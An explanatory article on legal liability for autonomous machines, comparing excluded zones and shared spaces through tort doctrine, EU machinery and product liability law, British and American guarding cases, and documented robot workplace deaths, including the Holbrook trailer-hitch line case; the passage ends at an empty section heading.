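# Liability for autonomous machines in zones closed to people and in shared spaces

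## Liability and the idea of an operating zone

Liability law for autonomous machines determines who pays when a machine working without continuous human control injures someone or damages property. Most of it is ordinary accident law, much of which depends on where the accident happens. If a driverless truck hits a pedestrian on a public street, its owner may owe large damages. If it hits the same person inside a locked depot, the owner may owe less, or someone else may have to pay.

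A machine's *operating zone* is the space in which it may act. The *operator* is the business that runs the machine and usually controls the zone. The *maker* is whoever designed, built, programmed or integrated the machine. Some operating zones are closed to people and others are open to them, and many of the legal consequences of that difference predate computers.

### The basic terms of liability

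A *tort* is a civil wrong. The injured person, not the state, brings the case, and the usual remedy is money, called damages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the claimant has to show only that each element of the wrong is more probable than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

*Negligence*, the careless injury of one person by another, produces more litigation than any other tort. Smith and Neznamov (2019), in *It's Not the Robot's Fault!*, a comparison of American and Russian law, list its elements as duty, breach, cause, scope of liability and damages. For example, a shopkeeper owes customers reasonable care over the state of the floor (duty) but leaves a puddle from a leaking freezer there for an hour (breach). A customer slips because of the puddle rather than a loose shoelace (cause) and breaks a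 wrist. The shopkeeper's liability covers the broken wrist but probably not a burglary at the customer's house during the hospital visit (scope of liability). The customer can recover the kinds of loss that courts recognise, such as medical bills (damages). A claimant must establish all five elements to win.

"Reasonable care" means the care of a reasonable person, not the best this particular defendant could manage. In the leading case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. His attempt to reduce the risk made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. In some American states, as Smith and Neznamov note, breaking certain laws automatically counts as a breach of duty, and courts accept no excuse, even from a bleeding driver who speeds to reach a hospital. A statute that requires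 a fence could work the same way.

*Strict liability* is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts blasting with dynamite, where the duty is simply not to injure, with driving a car, where the duty is not to injure negligently. A neighbour whose wall cracks must still prove that the blasting caused the damage. Countries differ on which activities carry strict liability. Russia's Civil Code lists means of transport among its abnormally dangerous activities, while most American states apply negligence rules to ordinary motor vehicles.

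*Product liability* is liability, mainly the maker's, for harm caused by a defective product. Smith and Neznamov illustrate its strict form with a 1944 California case about an exploding soda bottle. On their reading, the bottler had to pay even if it had inspected its bottles reasonably and the crack was impossible to find. Strict liability still requires a defect. If a truck swerves into an automated car at the last moment and no system could have avoided the crash, the car performed reasonably and its maker ordinarily owes nothing.

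In the harder case in their paper, a company simulates billions of kilometres of driving but misses one particular condition of sunlight, and its car steers into a truck. A negligence claim would be weak, because the company did what a reasonable company would do. Strict product liability would apply, but most American states have retreated from it for designs and warnings, which they now judge by the risks that were foreseeable at the time of sale.

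European law is changing in the claimant's favour. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives 9 December as the deadline for all 27 member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes a defect unless the maker rebuts this. The maker also keeps a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect.

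*Comparative fault* reduces an injured person's damages in proportion to that person's share of the blame. A cyclist without lights who is 30 percent to blame for a collision recovers 70 percent of the loss. If the cyclist were 60 percent to blame, about a dozen American states would still award the remaining 40 percent, according to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws*. More than thirty award nothing once the claimant's share reaches a limit, which is 50 or 51 percent in nearly all of them. A few states award nothing to a claimant who was at fault at all.

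### Removing the driver and removing the bystanders

People discussing autonomous machines tend to conflate removing the human who controls the machine with removing the people around it.

Most academic writing on robots and liability concerns the first. In *Liability for robots I*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) observe that the economic theory of accidents assumes a human injurer and a human victim, but machines are now taking over the injurer's decisions. They discuss what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap". If a machine changes its own rules of action as it learns, perhaps nobody has enough control over it to answer for what it does. In aircraft autopilot accidents, courts have so far generally made airlines pay rather than manufacturers, partly because the pilot has a duty to watch the system and override it.

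That dispute is about who is liable in place of the driver. It mostly doesn't change the victim's position, because a pedestrian has the same right to be on a crossing whether a person or a computer is steering.

Removing the bystanders is a different operation, and it can happen with a human at the controls. An ordinary train has a driver and runs on a track closed to the public. A driverless taxi has no driver and works in a crowd. This is why factory and railway law bear on autonomous machines at all: judges and legislators had to deal with dangerous machinery in closed spaces long before anyone automated the controls. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked in 1897 that the torts then occupying the courts came mainly from "railroads, factories, and the like". (Negligence no longer governs all of those accidents. Many legislatures have moved workplace injuries into compensation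 schemes.)

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 has separate provisions for how autonomous machines are controlled and how people near them are protected. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide from the automation company Pilz (2023). The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which all the essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. A supervisor may watch from a distance and may start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, but may not drive it in the ordinary sense. To protect people, the machine must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it. A machine could therefore comply with every rule about supervisors and still work among pedestrians.

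### Three ways of keeping people out

An *excluded zone* is an operating zone closed to people by a barrier, by law, or by both. A *shared space* is an operating zone that people are entitled to use while the machine is working. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), an international safety standard for driverless trucks, distinguishes a confined zone, an enclosure meant to keep everyone out, from a restricted zone, an enclosure meant to keep out unauthorised people. Both are excluded zones. The standard's public zone is open to anyone, with no training or awareness needed. Its general term, "operating zone", covers any defined area in which a truck works. Floor markings or a navigation system are enough to define one, so a zone can have an exact edge on the machine's map without anything to stop a person from crossing it.

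Three methods can separate people from a working machine. A physical barrier, such as a fence or a locked door, makes entry difficult. A legal prohibition makes entry wrongful, even where entry is easy. An operating rule requires the machine to stop when someone is present. The ISO standard describes one device for this, the "virtual bumper", a non-contact sensor whose signal can make a truck stop, slow down or change its path. An operating rule does not by itself create an excluded zone. If staff may walk down a warehouse aisle and the trucks stop for them, the aisle is a shared space, however reliable the sensors are.

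A zone may have a fence, a legal prohibition on entry, and an operating rule that halts the machine when the gate opens, but it can also have one without the others. A railway line may cross open country with no fence even though the law forbids anyone to walk on it, and a locked fence may block a path that villagers have a legal right to use. A freight yard may have a good fence whose gate somebody left open. The prohibition probably still stands there, but the barrier has failed at the one point where a person is likely to come in. If opening the gate cuts power to the machines, the operating rule still protects people who enter. If it doesn't, only the prohibition is left, and that doesn't protect a small child who can't read the sign.

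These differences matter in court because the failure of each method can implicate a different party. The operator is usually responsible for fences and gates, so an open gate is evidence about the operator's care. If a person ignores a prohibition on entry, that is relevant to what the operator owed them and to comparative fault. Sensors and stopping software come mostly from the maker, and their failure suggests a defect. If all three methods fail, the injured person may have a decent case against both the operator and the maker, though having ignored the prohibition may weaken it.

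### A freight yard and three accidents

A terminal tractor is a short, low-speed truck that moves trailers around a port or depot. FreightWaves' *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe* describes tractors running without safety drivers at the Estonian port of Muuga, after certification under the older EU Machinery Directive. In the United States, ISEE AI plans serial production of its autonomous yard trucks for 2027, according to Wasson's *How private yards became autonomous trucking's most promising frontier*. Some yards are meant to be shared with people. Driverless tractors from another company, Outrider, are meant to work alongside visiting truck drivers and the occasional pedestrian making a delivery or repair, according to Wasson's *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless yard operations*.

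Suppose a haulage company runs an autonomous tractor in a yard at the edge of a town. The yard has a fence, a gate and a sign forbidding entry, and the public has no reason to go inside. The tractor has sensors, and a remote supervisor can stop it. (Automated cars have a looser equivalent of the fence, called the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which a driving system is designed to work.) Closing the yard limits who might be hurt, but an accident could still injure people inside without permission, people inside with it, or people outside.

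The first accident happens at dusk. A visiting driver has left the gate open, and a woman walking to the bus stop cuts through the yard, where the tractor hits her while reversing with a trailer. She is an *intruder*, a person inside an excluded zone without permission. Because the zone is land, the legal term is *trespasser*. In her claim against the haulage company, she would start by arguing that the gate was open, and the company would start its defence by citing the sign. She may also have a claim against the tractor's maker. If the yard were in Europe and the tractor new enough for the 2024 directive, the visiting driver's mistake would not reduce the maker's liability to her for a defective tractor, but her own fault could.

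In the second accident, a technician goes in to free a jammed trailer coupling, and the tractor starts up and strikes him. He is an *authorised entrant*, a person whose job requires going into an excluded zone. The fence worked as intended but did not protect him. He needed a dependable way to keep the tractor still while he was within reach of it, so an inquiry would focus on procedures and restart controls and hardly at all on the gate.

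In the third case, the tractor fails to stop at the end of a row, goes through the fence and hits a cyclist on the road outside. This is an *escape*, harm that passes from inside an operating zone to people or property beyond it. The hayrick fire was also an escape. The cyclist did not enter the zone or ignore a sign, so comparative fault is not an issue unless he was riding badly. If the tractor also knocks down the wall of a neighbouring warehouse, the warehouse's owner must seek compensation under other law, because the directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes.

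The fence appears in all three stories, and its legal meaning is least settled in the first. On one view, the haulage company has a duty to keep people away from a dangerous machine, and it uses the fence to perform that duty. The open gate is then a breach of that duty, and the woman has a strong claim because the company should have kept her out of the yard. On the other view, the fence marks out ground where the company is entitled to run its machine without having to look out for strangers. The woman then infringed the company's right by walking in, the company owed her very little, and the open gate matters little. Comparative fault allows a court to reach a result between these two, but only after it has decided that the company owed her a duty of care.

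An excluded zone can be seen as creating either a duty to the people kept out of it or a right against them. Both views have a long history, the first mainly in factory law and the second mainly in railway law.

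## Factory law: the duty to keep people away from machines

Factory law makes fencing a duty that the employer owes to the people the fence keeps out. The classic British rule, section 14(1) of the Factories Act 1937, provided that every dangerous part of a machine "shall be securely fenced" (engines and transmission gear had their own sections). A part was exempt if its position or construction already made it as safe to "every person employed or working on the premises" as a fence would. The employer owed the duty to those same people. Where the nature of the work ruled out a fixed guard, the employer could instead fit a device that automatically kept the operator from touching the part.

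Breaking the rule was a crime. It also carried strict liability, so an injured worker who sued for damages had to prove only the breach and the injury it caused.

### The grindstone

Frost, a maintenance fitter with 25 years' experience, worked at a steelworks near Chester. In November 1951 he was grinding a piece of metal about four inches long when it flicked forward and trapped his thumb against the grinding wheel, which was turning at about 1,450 revolutions a minute. A hood covered the top and back of the wheel and a tool rest shielded the bottom, but six or seven inches were left exposed for grinding. The trial judge dismissed Frost's claim, saying that a complete cover would be more secure but would make the wheel "no use as a machine".

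In *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954), Lord Justice Somervell of the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge. He noted that Frost had been grinding an unusually small piece and could have used other appliances. He said that a lorry will also injure a man who steps out suddenly in front of it, and that Parliament could hardly have meant to make using a grindstone a criminal offence. The other two judges disagreed, so Frost won. The company appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and lost in March 1955.

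In *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, the Lords used foreseeability only to decide whether a part was dangerous. A part was dangerous if people could reasonably anticipate danger from using it without protection. In applying this test, an employer had to allow for lapses and could not assume "a skilled and careful man who never relaxes his vigilance". The employer had to fence a dangerous part securely, even if a secure fence would stop the work. The heading of the official law report, ICLR's *John Summers & Sons Ld. v. Frost* (1955), includes the phrase "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable". According to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018), the Lords also found no contributory negligence, so Frost kept all his damages.

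Expense did not excuse employers either. *The Factories Act 1961 Section 142*, a parliamentary debate in Hansard, describes a 1919 case in which a jury found that secure fencing was not commercially practicable, but the appeal court still held the employer liable.

Taken literally, this meant that many employers who owned a grindstone were committing a crime. Parliament therefore let ministers write exemptions. In a debate reported in Hansard (1963), the MP Niall MacDermot defended starting with absolute protection and then making regulations for the machines that can't meet it. Circular saws had such regulations, which described the required guard in detail, and an employer who fitted that guard was exempt from the general duty. This arrangement has an advantage over a rule of "fence it if you reasonably can", because a public authority, rather than the employer, decides which dangers workers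 must live with. But it depends on the authority actually making the regulations, and by 1963 those for grindstones had been in draft for 14 years.

MacDermot complained that the courts had also narrowed the duty by holding that employers need not guard against parts thrown out of a machine. Lord Simonds had given the reason in 1946: "The fence is intended to keep the worker out".

### The pigeon

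Unlike Frost, the injured worker in *Uddin v Associated Portland Cement Manufacturers Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 1965) was not doing his job. Uddin, a machinery attendant at a cement factory, had seen a pigeon behind a revolving shaft. To catch it, he climbed a vertical ladder to a platform where he knew he was not allowed, stood on top of a machine and leaned over the shaft. The unfenced shaft, which had projecting studs, caught his clothing, and he lost an arm. The court held the employer liable but put 80 percent of the responsibility on Uddin, so he could recover only 20 percent of his loss.

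Uddin recovered some damages mainly because section 14 identified the people it protected by their status. He was a person employed on the premises, and he was still one at the top of the ladder. Lord Justice Pearce found nothing in the Act to justify protecting a worker only while "acting within the scope of his employment". The employer's duty came from the statute, so the employer could not narrow it by instruction. If the duty had rested on permission, the employer could have argued that the permission ended at the foot of the ladder.

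The purpose of the rule supports the same answer, because a duty to fence only against sensible behaviour would leave out the workers who most need protection. A note on a health and safety law blog, *Uddin v. Associated Portland Cement Mfrs. Ltd.* (2010), concludes that an employer who relies on a machine part's awkward position instead of a guard should foresee that a workman "may be stupid in his behaviour".

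The size of Uddin's award depended on a separate law, the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. Until then, a claimant's own negligence was a complete bar to damages, and the legal scholar Steele explains that the Act replaced this bar with a reduction. The Act's wording, reproduced in Farrar's Building's *Contributory Negligence*, counts breach of statutory duty as a kind of fault, so a court could weigh the missing fence against Uddin's foolish climb. Before the Act, he could have proved the same breach and still recovered nothing. He would also recover nothing in most American states, because his 80 percent share of the blame is far over their limit for recovering damages.

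But the duty did not cover everyone. In 1964, in a case about an injured window cleaner, the House of Lords said it was nothing new to read laws made for workers as not applying to other visitors. The summary of the later case *McDonald v National Grid Electricity Transmission Plc* lists that ruling among its authorities. The woman who cuts through a freight yard on the way to her bus would therefore have struggled to claim under section 14, because she neither worked there nor had come to do a job. Uddin's case helps her less than it first appears to, because he was an intruder only on the platform, not in the factory as a whole.

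Britain has since replaced the 1937 rule. Regulation 11 of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 requires employers either to prevent access to the dangerous part or to stop its movement before any part of a person enters the danger zone. Fixed guards still come first where they are practicable. Since October 2013, under the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act, a worker generally cannot sue for breach of such regulations alone, so a worker in Uddin's position would now have to prove negligence. He might well succeed, given a bare shaft with studs on it, but his claim would be harder to win than under the 1937 rule.

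### The American test: who will predictably be in the danger zone?

American federal law enforces machine guarding through penalties. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and issues citations for violations. If an employer contests a citation, the Secretary of Labor must prove the violation before an independent tribunal, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC). An injured worker receives none of the penalty money and normally claims workers' compensation, whether or not the citation is upheld.

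The general rule is 29 CFR 1910.212(a)(1). Employers must provide "one or more methods of machine guarding" to protect the operator and other employees in the machine area. Barrier guards qualify, and so do two-hand controls and electronic safety devices. Lawyers call this a performance standard, because it prescribes the result and leaves the employer to choose the means. To prove a violation the Secretary has to show that:

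1. the standard applies to the machine;
2. the employer failed to comply with it;
3. employees were exposed to the hazard;
4. the employer knew of the condition, or could have known with reasonable diligence.

The leading decision on exposure is OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Fabricated Metal Products, Inc.*, from November 1997. The company made small metal parts on automatic power presses in Naugatuck, Connecticut, and OSHA inspected the plant in 1993, according to an OSHRC notice. Most of the presses had no guards where the plungers came down or around the rotating camshafts. The inspector saw one employee, who seemed to be adjusting a sensor, with a hand about six inches from a plunger for 30 to 45 seconds. Another had a hand 12 to 14 inches away while cleaning a running press with compressed air. The Secretary conceded that nobody needed to touch the moving parts to do their work, but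 was concerned that somebody would slip.

The Secretary argued that workers were exposed whenever contact was physically possible, unless it would be "freakish or suicidal". The Commission replied that this would eliminate the burden of proving exposure. It required proof that employee entry into the "zone of danger" was reasonably predictable, whether because the work demanded it or for another reason, including inadvertence.

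That zone can be very small. Here it was only the openings and shafts themselves, not the floor around them. Most of the openings were a quarter of an inch high, and all were at least three feet off the ground. Barrels of scrap and boxes of finished parts stood in the way, and the barrels counted in law as a partial barrier even though they were there to collect metal. There was no evidence of an injury from a shaft in 16 years or more. The Commission thought a fall that put someone's hand into one of those gaps too unlikely and dismissed both charges.

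OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Aerospace Testing Alliance*, decided in September 2020, involved an actual injury. The company ran a sheet metal shop at an Air Force base in Tullahoma, Tennessee. In May 2016, an employee with over 20 years' experience was using a power shear to cut a three-inch piece of metal from a six-inch one. Before the shear's blade falls, a row of pistons comes down to clamp the metal. Each piston is surrounded by a bell-shaped guard. The piece was so small that the employee had to hold it steady. His gloved fingers wouldn't fit under the guard, so he took off his glove and slid a finger under it. He then pressed the foot pedal by accident, and the piston crushed his fingertip.

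An administrative law judge found a violation and imposed a $6,300 penalty. She had some strong evidence in the manufacturer's manual, which had recommended replacing that type of guard since at least 1984, and in the industry standard, which called for a guard that reached about an inch and a half further out. The Commission reversed her decision, concluding that the Secretary had not proved the second element, failure to comply. It held that the injury "does not, by itself, establish" that the guard was inadequate. Three other operators had testified that they never put their fingers under the guards, and the injured man had contradicted himself about whether doing so was normal practice. He could also have used a longer piece of metal, a scrap piece to hold the work, or a band saw.

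The Secretary had cited older decisions in which the Commission refused to let employers rely on workers behaving well. The Commission said those cases involved no guard at all. According to the National Law Review, the decision limits that principle so that it does not apply when an employee deliberately bypasses an otherwise adequate guard.

The facts are very close to Frost's. Each man was an experienced metalworker who hurt his hand while working on an unusually small piece of metal, and each had other tools available. Somervell made those same points when he dissented in 1954. The outcomes differed partly because the Tennessee worker deliberately reached around a guard, while Frost's thumb slipped onto a part that had none. The rules also differ, although both countries accept that one accident doesn't prove a machine dangerous. In Britain, predictability decided whether a part was dangerous,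 and a dangerous part had to be securely fenced. In the United States, predictability also decides whether the guard is good enough, so a guard that a determined worker can get around may still comply.

An employer running autonomous machines would much prefer the American version of this duty, because the employer can defend an imperfect barrier with favourable evidence of how people actually behave near it.

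### The European choice: enclose or detect

The British and American rules bind employers, whereas the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires makers to meet its design requirements before a machine reaches the market. For autonomous mobile machinery, section 3.3.3 of Annex III lets the maker choose enclosure, detection or both, subject to the risk assessment.

The 1937 Act accepted an automatic device only where a fixed guard was impossible. Section 3.3.3 has no such ranking, so a maker whose risk assessment supports detection does not first have to show that a fence would be unworkable. One reason appears in the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), which mention machines able to operate in unstructured environments such as construction sites. Nobody can keep a permanent fence around a site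 whose layout changes every week. Large fields present a similar problem, and ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) sets out design principles for systems that keep a farm machine inside its "autonomous operating zone".

European law also protects more people than section 14 did. The regulation's recitals refer to protecting persons, "in particular workers and consumers", and to risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. That wording includes a stranger who wanders into a freight yard, whether or not she has a reason to be there. The regulation doesn't itself award her damages, but a breach of it would help her prove a defect under the 2024 product liability directive.

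The regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. The *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy confirmed the date in August 2026, as did *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. Some older documents give 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a comparison by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked to delay only the cybersecurity requirements, to December 2027.

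A camera system that recognises people and stops a machine could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for such systems into machinery law. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them, and they must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data and reporting serious incidents. The requirements will cover an AI system only if it has a safety function and the machine belongs to a category subject to outside assessment. Some makers in those categories can avoid the assessment by following approved standards. In a memorandum attached by the Department for the Economy, the British government says it expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

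For about a year and a half, then, makers may sell machines that rely on AI to detect people before machinery law has detailed requirements for that AI. The essential safety requirements still apply in full during this period, EUROGIP notes, and makers can use standards written under the AI Act to show that they comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to also assess risks against the current state of science and technology to avoid liability. That assessment would also help a maker that later relies on the directive's defence for undiscoverable defects.

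### Proof after the fence comes down

After an accident, an investigator can check whether a fence or guard was in place and measure any gap. In the Tennessee case, the opening under the guard was about five-eighths of an inch. When a detection system fails, the investigator may find only an injured person beside a machine in good working order.

This change is furthest along in industrial robots. For decades, the usual arrangement was a robot arm in a cage, with a gate that cut the power when it opened. In 2025, ISO revised its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, for the first time since 2011, and added guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace that had been in a separate document. The revision also moves away from the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge can be dangerous holding a blade, so the assessment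 has to cover the combination of arm, tool, workpiece and layout. That combination often comes from an integrator, the firm that assembles and sets up the system, rather than from the arm's manufacturer. Both the integrator and the manufacturer are plausible defendants after an accident.

One accepted method is to keep a minimum distance between person and robot and stop the robot if the person gets closer. This distance is the sum of how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes, how far the robot travels in that time, and an allowance for sensor error and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor registers it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres and the robot 0.3, so with an allowance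 of 0.25 metres, the minimum distance is 1.35 metres.

Suppose the robot now carries a heavier load and needs 0.8 seconds to stop, so the minimum distance becomes about 2.2 metres. If nobody changed the setting, the robot can hit a person even though the sensor detects them when it should. The fault might be the integrator's for choosing the setting, the operator's for adding the load, or the maker's for overstating how well the brakes work. A claimant who can't say which may have trouble proving negligence against any of them.

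ISO 10218 also allows some applications where the robot may touch people, within force and pressure limits that vary by body part. In these cases, contact alone is very weak evidence that the limits were exceeded, so the dispute is about how hard the robot pressed and where.

An ordinary robot arm is usually safe once it stops, but a two-legged humanoid robot has to keep balancing, so cutting its power to protect someone may make it fall on them. Early commercial users dealt with this by the traditional method of separating robots from people, as in a warehouse near Atlanta where Agility Robotics' Digit began moving containers in 2024. ISO has started a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Once such robots work outside separated areas, an investigator will have to ask where the robot ended up as well as whether it stopped.

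How much of this the injured person must explain depends on the wording of the duty. The automatic device in the 1937 Act had to prevent the operator from touching the part, so if the operator touched it, the device had failed and the operator hardly needed to explain why. Section 3.3.3 instead concerns the equipment itself. A machine with no enclosure and no detection plainly violates it, but one with good sensors that misses a person in a grey coat at dusk may not. The American rule is no easier on the person bringing the case, since an injury alone doesn't show that a safeguard was inadequate.

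The explanation for an accident is probably in the machine's data, which the operator or the maker holds. For machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn, the Machinery Regulation requires the safety system's decisions to be recorded and the data kept for a year, but only so that the maker can show the authorities that the machine complies. The product liability directive is more useful to an injured person. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the machine was defective.

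Those records may hurt the claimant's case by showing that he ran at the machine or covered its sensor. Comparative fault could then eliminate most of his award, as it did Uddin's. But if the records show that forty other people walked down the same aisle that month, the operator would find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted the claimant would do so too.

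## Workers who must enter the zone

The technician in the freight yard went in to free a jammed coupling, so a better fence would not have helped him. Workers have to enter nearly every excluded zone, because machines jam, sensors get dirty and programs need adjusting. OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987) described a new type of factory employee, the "corrective maintenance worker", who adjusts robots' speeds, corrects their grips and frees jams. These workers are authorised entrants, and they need the machine to stay still, or at least to move slowly, while they are within its reach.

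### Lockout, interlocks and live robots

The basic protection is *lockout*. Before starting work, the worker cuts the machine's power, locks the switch so nobody can turn it back on, and attaches a name tag. Only that worker may remove the lock. Anandan (2015) points out in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article for a robotics trade association, that compressed air or a spring under tension can move a machine even after someone unplugs it. A federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires American employers to control electricity and these other energy sources during servicing and maintenance.

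Opening an *interlocked gate* stops the machine's automatic operation. To restart it, a worker must close the gate and press a switch outside the barrier. But a colleague can do both while someone is still inside, perhaps out of sight behind a press. A lock prevents this because the person inside has the key.

Some work in the zone must be done with the robot's power on. A programmer often teaches a robot its movements with a *teach pendant*, a handheld control, while standing close enough to see exactly where the gripper goes. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, the programmer may be inside the robot's reach with the normal safeguards switched off. In place of those safeguards, the robot has to move slowly. The 1987 guidelines cited a recommended limit of 250 millimetres per second, at which an arm half a metre away takes two seconds to reach the programmer.

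Finding a fault can also require power. Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, told Anandan that probably 95 percent of repairs after a breakdown require it at some point. He had investigated an accident at a car-parts supplier, where a maintenance worker spent 40 minutes disabling a gate's interlock. An operator later went in, and the robot started up and injured her, though not seriously. Managers believed that nobody should ever defeat an interlock, but the operator had gone in to set a gauge that needed electricity, and a working interlock would have cut all the power when the gate opened. The time spent disabling it would be strong evidence in a dispute over whether someone would predictably enter that cell with the power on.

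### The first deaths

On 21 July 1984, a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience walked or climbed into the reach of a working robot, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" and kept pressing. A worker at the next machine heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The operator died five days later.

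In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) investigated the death for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency. They thought the man's own behaviour may have been the main factor. He had recently completed a week's training on the robot, and colleagues had warned him not to go in while it was running.

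That reading is generous to the company. The gate was interlocked, but there was a 32-inch gap beside it and another of 19 inches at the other end of the safety rail. The pole meant to stop the arm if it moved erratically created the place where the robot crushed him. Colleagues had also seen him inside before, so his entry was predictable. After his death, the company replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) recommended interlocked gates with a second layer of sensors behind them, and a colleague standing by to switch off the robot whenever someone had to work within its reach.

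Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four earlier ones in Japan:

- A repairman climbed a safety fence, and a robot pushed him into a grinding machine.
- A worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and a robot crushed him.
- A worker restarted a robot before he was clear of it.
- A worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach, and it killed the colleague.

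All five victims were experienced workers who had gone in to fix something themselves. In each case, the robot struck from behind and crushed the worker against other equipment. The investigators also said that all five had broken safety measures, deliberately or by accident, but this seems unfair to the man whose colleague started the welding robot.

The 1984 death was the first robot-related death that American authorities documented publicly at the time. A later NIOSH study, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), dates the first American robot death to 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

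### Counting deaths and injuries

Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the victim. Descriptions of 24 deaths, or 58.5 percent, mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of these specified the type of work, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

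These shares are minimums, because some descriptions were very brief. Maintenance appeared in 42 percent of cases in the first half of the period and 73 percent in the second, but better record-keeping could explain some or all of the rise. Layne did not count how many victims had gone past a barrier. Ten descriptions mentioned a robot cell, cage or light curtain, but this doesn't show how the person got inside or whether they had permission.

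The total is uncertain too. Layne thought his search had probably missed some deaths, and ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for the shorter period 1992 to 2015. The census had no separate code for robots, so both counts depended on keywords. Still, if most deaths happen during maintenance, an hour of it is probably far more dangerous than an hour of normal running, because robots presumably spend much more time in production than under repair. Non-fatal injuries may be spread more evenly. In a Swedish series of 36 injuries that Sanderson and colleagues cite, 15 happened during repair, programming or setting up and 14 during normal operation.

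*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger count that covers injuries of every severity. Reviewers read 2,399 candidate claims and confirmed 1,076. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period. About a fifth of the injuries came from overexertion and similar strains, such as hurting one's back while loading parts. The robot was uncaged in 336 claims and caged in 150, and the reviewers couldn't tell in the other 590. These figures don't measure how well cages work, because the study doesn't give the number of caged and uncaged robots in use.

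### The trailer hitch line

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia Main, a car-parts factory in Michigan. On 7 July 2015, a robot killed her on a line that made trailer hitch assemblies for Ford pickup trucks. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, the federal judge, Jarbou (2021), set out the most likely sequence of events, and the parties agreed on most of it.

The line had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. A robot in zone 130 placed parts in fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them. A robot in zone 150 then lifted out the finished assemblies to cool. During production, the walls stayed partly lowered so that the robots could pass parts over them.

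To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls to keep out the robots next door, which kept working. The worker then had to put a tagged lock on the open door so that it couldn't close.

That day, the zone 150 robot reached into zone 140 for a hitch that was sitting crookedly in its fixture. It couldn't lift the hitch and stalled across the wall between the zones. Holbrook entered zone 150 and saw the problem. To fix it, she had to stand in zone 140 and guide the robot free with its teach pendant. The procedure was to go back out, walk to the door of zone 140 and press the button there. Instead, she climbed over the wall. The wall should have risen and blocked her way when she shut down zone 150, but the stalled robot was lying across it and holding it down.

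Because she had not used the door, the robots in zone 140 still had power, and the wall between zones 130 and 140 stayed down. Sensors in zone 140 checked whether each fixture was full, but if a part shifted by four millimetres they could register a full fixture as empty. This seems to have happened after she moved the stalled robot. A robot from zone 130 brought in a new hitch assembly and crushed her head against the one already in the fixture. The welding robots then started on the new part and burned her face.

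Within hours, the line had new programming that shut it down entirely when anyone opened any door. Jarbou noted that the change may have covered only most of the zones, including the three involved in the accident. The controls now handled several zones as one, though the walls between them remained.

Holbrook was authorised to enter zone 150 but was arguably an intruder in zone 140, a few steps away, much as Uddin was on the platform where he went after the pigeon.

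### Why the family sued the makers

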